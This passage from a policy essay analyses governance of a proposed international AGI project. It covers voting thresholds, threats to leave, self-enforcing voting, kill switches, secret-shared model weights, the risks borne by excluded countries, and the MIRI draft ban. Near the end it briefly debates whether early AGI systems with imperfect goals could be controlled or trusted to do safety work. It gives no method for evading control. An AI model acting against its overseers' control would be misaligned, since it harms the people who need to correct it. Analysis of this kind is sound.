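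The Council would also accept more risk if cautious members left. If members 1, 2 and 3 of the example council left in protest, six would remain, a two-thirds majority would take four votes, and the limit would rise from 0.1% to 0.5%. If members 7, 8 and 9 left instead, the limit would fall to 0.05%, but the world might be no safer, because those three could then build whatever they liked.

### What a threat to leave is worth

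Suppose the example council requires unanimity, and member 8 says it will build the system alone unless the others approve the next run. The others think there is an even chance that the threat is serious, and that a hurried national project would carry a 2% risk of catastrophe. Waiting therefore now carries a 1% risk (*q* in the tolerance formula), which raises member 1's tolerance from 0.001% to about 1%. All nine members now vote for a run with a 0.9% risk, which only three would have approved before the threat.

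The same threat would raise the limit to about 1.1% under a two-thirds rule and 1.2% under a simple majority. Member 8 can raise the limit without a majority or special voting rights if it is able to build AGI alone and has a reputation for recklessness.

If member 1 threatened to leave, that would not change the danger to the others or their votes unless member 1 controlled something the project needed. Some of the founders in MacAskill's plan do. The Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Germany are included because of their place in the semiconductor supply chain. Forethought suggests that such countries could threaten to withhold chips or chipmaking machines, or forbid their citizens to work on American AI projects. MacAskill proposes these threats as ways to bring the United States into the project, but they could also help keep it there. They would work best early, because chips already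 in American data centres would keep running.

A bold member would also have to decide whether leaving was worth it. If nine members share the benefits of a system equally, a member that built the system alone would get nine times as much. Member 5, which tolerates a 0.2% risk inside the project, would then tolerate about 1.8%. But it would have to pay the whole cost and do without its partners' chips and researchers. Under the plan, countries that train frontier models without permission also lose access to AI-related trade, which would hurt a small country more than the United States. The draft treaty has no clause on withdrawal.

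### When losers comply

Most theories of voting assume that someone enforces the result. Maggi and Morelli drop that assumption in *Self Enforcing Voting in International Organizations* (2003, published in the *American Economic Review* in 2006). In their model, governments face a long series of proposals for joint action, such as adopting a common tariff. An action works only if every member takes part. Each member privately learns whether a proposal would leave it better or worse off, but when the members choose the voting rule, none knows whether it will gain or lose from future proposals.

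For example, suppose an action brings a gain of 5 to each member that supports it and a loss of 7 to each that opposes it. With nine members, the total is positive if at least six support it, since 6 × 5 − 3 × 7 = 9. If a court could enforce the result, requiring six votes would be the best rule.

Without a court, a member on the losing side can refuse to take part and save itself 7. The others then stop cooperating with it for good. Let *U* be the average value of the voting rule to a member at each decision, and let δ be the weight a member gives to the next decision compared with the current one. The losing member complies only if

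7 ≤ δ*U*/(1 − δ).

If each member is equally likely to support or oppose any proposal, *U* is about 0.40 under the six-vote rule. A member that loses a vote then complies only if it gives the next decision at least 95% as much weight as the current one. In effect, it must expect future cooperation to be worth more than 17 average decisions.

Unanimity never forces a member to act against its own interests, so it needs no enforcement. But it blocks most useful actions, and in this example it is worth only about a fortieth as much as the six-vote rule. Raising the threshold to seven or eight votes would not solve the problem, because an outvoted member would still save 7 by refusing, and the rule would be worth less. Maggi and Morelli therefore find that the best self-enforcing rule is either unanimity or the rule that would be best if a court could enforce it.

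Majority rule survives more easily when governments are stable, make decisions often and usually agree. Agreement makes the organisation more valuable to its members, so they have more to lose by defying it, even though members who agree could also manage more easily with unanimity. Side payments can help too, although a member may refuse to pay. Members may need unanimity for issues with high stakes even if they settle routine matters by majority, as the European Union does by requiring unanimity for foreign policy and the admission of new members.

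Most of these conditions count against majority rule in an AGI project. The stakes are extremely high, and elections change governments every few years. There might also be few decisions left to make, perhaps only six reviews while computing power grows a hundredfold. A member that expected the last review to lead to AGI might care very little about its partners' cooperation afterwards.

The model must be reversed to cover the threat to build alone. One capable member can carry out a training run, but a pause requires every member capable of building to take part. If those members care little about future cooperation, they will therefore pause only when all of them want to. Suppose only members 6 and 8 could build alone. At least one of them would keep working until the risk passed member 8's tolerance of 2%, even if the treaty let three members order a halt.

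Maggi and Morelli assume that members are alike when they choose the rule. They suspect that if some had less to lose from a break-up, the best rule would often give those members a veto. In the model in Caro-Burnett's later paper, *Optimal voting rules for international organizations*, the best self-enforcing arrangement gives votes to only some of the countries under a wide range of conditions. MacAskill's plan follows a similar logic by giving the United States 52% of the votes. This may be necessary to keep the strongest member in, but it means the allies must rely mostly on their safeguards to restrain it.

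### Kill switches and divided weights

To back up its voting rules, MacAskill's plan would put half of the project's computing power in the United States and half in the other founding countries. If the United States seized the data centres in its territory, it could still carry out the project's largest training run, but the run would take about twice as long.

The plan doesn't specify how many of the founders' leaders must agree before they can use the data centres' kill switches. The table shows how much that number matters, assuming that the nine members of the example council agree on how large the risk is and that each is willing to shut down a run once the risk exceeds its tolerance.

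| Members needed to use the switch | Risk at which the run stops |
|---|---|
| Any one | Above 0.001% |
| Any three | Above 0.05% |
| Five | Above 0.2% |
| Six | Above 0.5% |

If any one founder can use the switch alone, every training run needs the continuing consent of all nine, regardless of the treaty's majority rules. The American majority could then start a run but could not finish it if any founder objected.

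In practice, a cautious government would hesitate to shut down a run worth billions of dollars over a 0.002% risk, because doing so could end the alliance. The real limit would probably be higher than 0.001%. A switch that any member can use alone also gives each member something to bargain with and gives hackers nine governments to attack instead of one. Honest mistakes would also stop many safe runs, as they would under unanimity.

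MacAskill says in footnotes to Forethought's *An international project to develop AGI* that the United States plausibly would not accept such switches. He mentions a much weaker alternative, suggested by Lukas Finnveden, in which each founder owns a fixed share of the chips and can destroy only its own. If the other eight founders divided half of the chips equally, each could remove about 6% of the project's computing power. One worried member could slow a run slightly, and all eight together could only halve its speed.

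MacAskill suggests using Shamir's secret sharing so that unlocking the encrypted model weights takes six of the nine founders. The method hides the key in a curve. Two points determine a straight line, and six points determine a curve described by a fifth-degree equation. Each founder holds one point on the curve, and the key is the height at which the curve crosses the vertical axis. Any six founders can reconstruct the curve and find the key, but five pooling their points learn nothing about it.

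Any four founders could therefore keep a stored model locked, which would hold the example council to its two-thirds limit of 0.1%. But the model has to be unlocked before anyone can use it, and the founders cannot take back their shares of the key while the model is running. Whoever controls the computers might also copy the weights then. To keep control, the project would need hardware that protected the weights in use, and would have to lock the model again at fixed intervals. MacAskill includes the scheme only if it proves technically feasible. Even then, a member that left could still train a new model.

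A licence would be harder to evade than a switch. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, the draft agreement that the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) published in November 2025, mentions chips that would stop working unless several governments kept renewing their approval. A worried government would have to act to use a switch, but it could stop these chips just by withholding its approval, so they would stop working if the governments deadlocked.

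MIRI's draft also requires a government to give 12 months' notice before leaving and, before it goes, to surrender its large clusters of AI chips or make them permanently unusable. After it left, other countries could still use sanctions, sabotage or military strikes against it if they had credible evidence that it was building superintelligence, meaning AI much more capable than humans at every mental task. The draft's commentary acknowledges that such barriers can fail. North Korea left the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty and built nuclear weapons despite sanctions. Threats of force would be least credible against the United States and China, which have nuclear weapons and are the countries most able to build superintelligence alone.

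### Counting people outside the project

The nine founding countries in MacAskill's plan have about 770 million people, roughly 9% of the world's population. A catastrophe could also kill the other 91%, whose governments would have little or no say in whether to take that risk.

Suppose a catastrophe would do 999 times as much harm to the whole world as the next step would do good. An impartial decision-maker would accept a risk of up to 0.1%. Now suppose the founders would receive all the benefit and count only their own people's losses, which are 9% of the total. The loss they counted would be about 90 times the benefit, so they would accept a risk of up to 1.1%. That is 11 times the impartial limit, and they could accept it even if they were peaceful, democratic and perfectly rational.

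The founders would tolerate less risk if they gave even a little weight to outsiders' lives. If they counted a foreigner's life a tenth as much as a citizen's, they would accept a risk of about 0.55%. If they counted it half as much, they would accept about 0.18%.

The plan reserves 10% of the equity for outside countries, which would only slightly narrow the gap between the risk they would accept and the risk the founders would accept. If the founders kept the rest and all the benefits were divided in proportion to equity, the founders would accept a risk of about 1.0% instead of 1.1%. The outsiders would receive a tenth of the benefits and suffer 91% of the losses, so they would accept a risk of only about 0.011%. Both groups would agree on 0.1% if they received benefits in proportion to their populations. These figures exaggerate the gap to the extent that the benefits spread without profit-sharing,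 as a cheap cure for cancer might.

Outsiders would have trouble using their equity to influence the project. Countries would split half of the reserved 10% equally and the other half in proportion to population. Nigeria, with about 240 million people, would receive roughly 0.2%. Only countries that had contributed more than 1% of the investment would have seats on the project's board.

Giving outsiders ordinary votes could change the risk limit substantially. If three countries that tolerated a 0.01% risk joined the example council, a two-thirds majority would need eight of the twelve votes, and the limit would fall from 0.1% to 0.01%. But outsiders are not necessarily cautious. Poor countries could reasonably accept more risk than rich ones in return for a real share of the growth, and a government that cared little about the project could sell its vote.

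Forethought's *AGI and World Government* (2026) gives practical reasons against giving every country, or every person, an equal vote. With one vote per country, about 100 small countries would each have at least 100 times as much voting power per person as the United States. With one vote per person, a country might seize control after AGI by rapidly creating digital citizens. The note also argues that the United States would be unlikely to accept a global democracy, and that insisting on one could lead it to build AGI alone.

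It also argues that including every country would gain fairly little in the long run. Moving from one ruler to a government that represents 100 million people increases the number represented by eight factors of ten, while moving from hundreds of millions to 8 billion adds only about one more. Counting in factors of ten is a poor way to think about risk, where a factor of about ten separates a tolerance of 0.1% from one of 1.1%, though it may be a fair way to think about the variety of moral views that shape the future.

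The same note points out that neither a coalition nor a global democracy would represent most of the beings who matter morally, because most of them do not exist yet. Future people have an especially strong interest in caution when the choice is between building AGI now and building it later. A delay of a few years would barely harm them, but extinction would prevent them from living at all. If a Council counted ten future lives lost for every present one and weighted them all equally, a tolerance of 0.1% would fall to about 0.009%. Not everyone agrees that preventing a life harms anyone, so members could reasonably disagree about how much weight to give future lives.

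A Council could appoint someone to vote for future people, but the members would choose that person and might pick someone who shared their views. A right to information could be easier to agree on. Under MIRI's draft, the governing council may invite other countries to join its debates and see sensitive evidence, but not to vote. Those countries could at least challenge a risk estimate before anyone acted on it.

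Excluded countries also have leverage over the project. Forethought warns that if they expect it to dominate the world, they may steal model weights, cut corners on safety to catch up, or attack data centres. It therefore recommends giving them large benefits and credible promises to respect their sovereignty. Such promises would be hard to make credible, because a project with a decisive technological lead could break them.

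### Whether any project should be exempt from a halt

Plans for a joint project usually forbid everyone else to train frontier systems. Critics object that these systems would also be dangerous if the joint project built them. Governments would cap training because nobody, including the project, knows how to make systems above the cap safe. A Council can prevent reckless competition, but approving a system does not make it controllable.

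MIRI's researchers take this view, arguing that no company, regulator or international body knows how to make a superintelligence pursue human goals, and that the only acceptable plan is to wait, potentially for decades. Their draft agreement would ban research that would make AI more capable and training runs above 10<sup>24</sup> operations, a thousandth of the threshold in MacAskill's treaty. The coalition would be open to all countries, but its Executive Council would initially consist of the United States and China, each with a veto.

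| Decision | Who decides | If the two governments disagree |
|---|---|---|
| Training between 10<sup>22</sup> and 10<sup>24</sup> operations | Inspectors from both governments | The run does not start |
| An exception above 10<sup>24</sup>, for uses such as medicine | The technical body, unless either government vetoes it | The run does not start |
| An emergency tightening of the limits | The technical body's director, for 30 days | The tightening lapses |
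| Amending the agreement to lift the ban | Both governments | The ban stays |

Lifting the ban would therefore require unanimity between two members. If one government tolerated a 0.1% risk and the other 2%, the ban would last until they agreed that the risk was no more than 0.1%. But the government that tolerated 2% could also stop the limits from becoming stricter by letting an emergency change expire. That could matter a great deal if algorithms keep improving. The draft cites an estimate that better algorithms have cut the computing needed for a given level of capability threefold each year. If the research ban failed and that trend continued for five years, a run at the 10<sup>24</sup> limit would then achieve what would have taken about 240 times as much computing at the start.

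MIRI suggests several conditions for lifting the ban. Researchers should have a several-year record of solving AI control problems and should agree that their methods would work on superintelligence. There should be strong protection against misuse, and the world should have set up a cautious, globally monitored AI project. So MIRI's plan could also end in a joint project, and much of its disagreement with MacAskill is about when the project should start.

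The conditions do not specify an acceptable probability of catastrophe. The researchers call a 10% chance of extinction unacceptable but do not say what would be low enough. They also accept that leaders might one day have to compare the danger of lifting the ban with the danger of a secret project. A Council makes the same comparison when it takes *q* into account in its votes, so a ban would only postpone the problem of risk tolerance.

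MacAskill argues for letting one project continue because a monopoly would give its members time to pause. He wants the project to fund training runs perhaps three or ten times larger than they would otherwise be, which would bring AGI sooner but give the project a lead that would let it be cautious. Forethought adds that he prefers a later pause because, once AI systems can do the work of human researchers, many more of them could work on safety. He thinks systems of roughly human ability could be controlled, or even paid, if their goals were not quite right.

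MIRI's researchers doubt this. Early AGI systems might be impossible to control, and might not solve the problem quickly even if they were willing to help. More capable systems would have a better chance, but building them would mean taking the risk that the research was meant to remove. Whether to pause before or after this point therefore depends mainly on whether researchers can get trustworthy work from systems they do not fully trust.

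*Why not use international cooperation to build AI safely*, from the website of the 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, predicts that members would not use the time. It cites the Chernobyl disaster and the loss of the space shuttle Challenger, which launched after managers had already delayed it three times, and expects that an AI project that failed three safety tests would press ahead at the fourth. Two disasters are weak evidence, because they leave out the tests and launches that managers postponed repeatedly without harm. But the prediction fits the laboratory finding that people accept less certainty the longer they have waited.

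A monopoly would at least remove the usual excuse for hurrying. If nobody outside the project could build a dangerous system, *q* would be close to zero, and members would have to justify each step by its benefits alone. Enforcing a monopoly would require tracking chips and inspecting data centres around the world, much as a full halt would. Governments that could do this could probably enforce a halt as well, so they would be choosing to let their own project continue.

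MacAskill has become less sure that an international project is desirable. He now thinks it more likely that using AI to do AI research will speed up progress only modestly, and that companies will learn to control their systems for ordinary commercial reasons. In *Idea*, MacAskill (2026) proposes a smaller step, in which governments define in advance the point at which AI begins to accelerate dangerously. Once a panel of experts confirmed that AI had reached that point, the United States would pause frontier development for one month and call a global convention. Countries with no seat in any project might then have a say before the most consequential decisions, though a month is very little time to agree on how much risk to accept.
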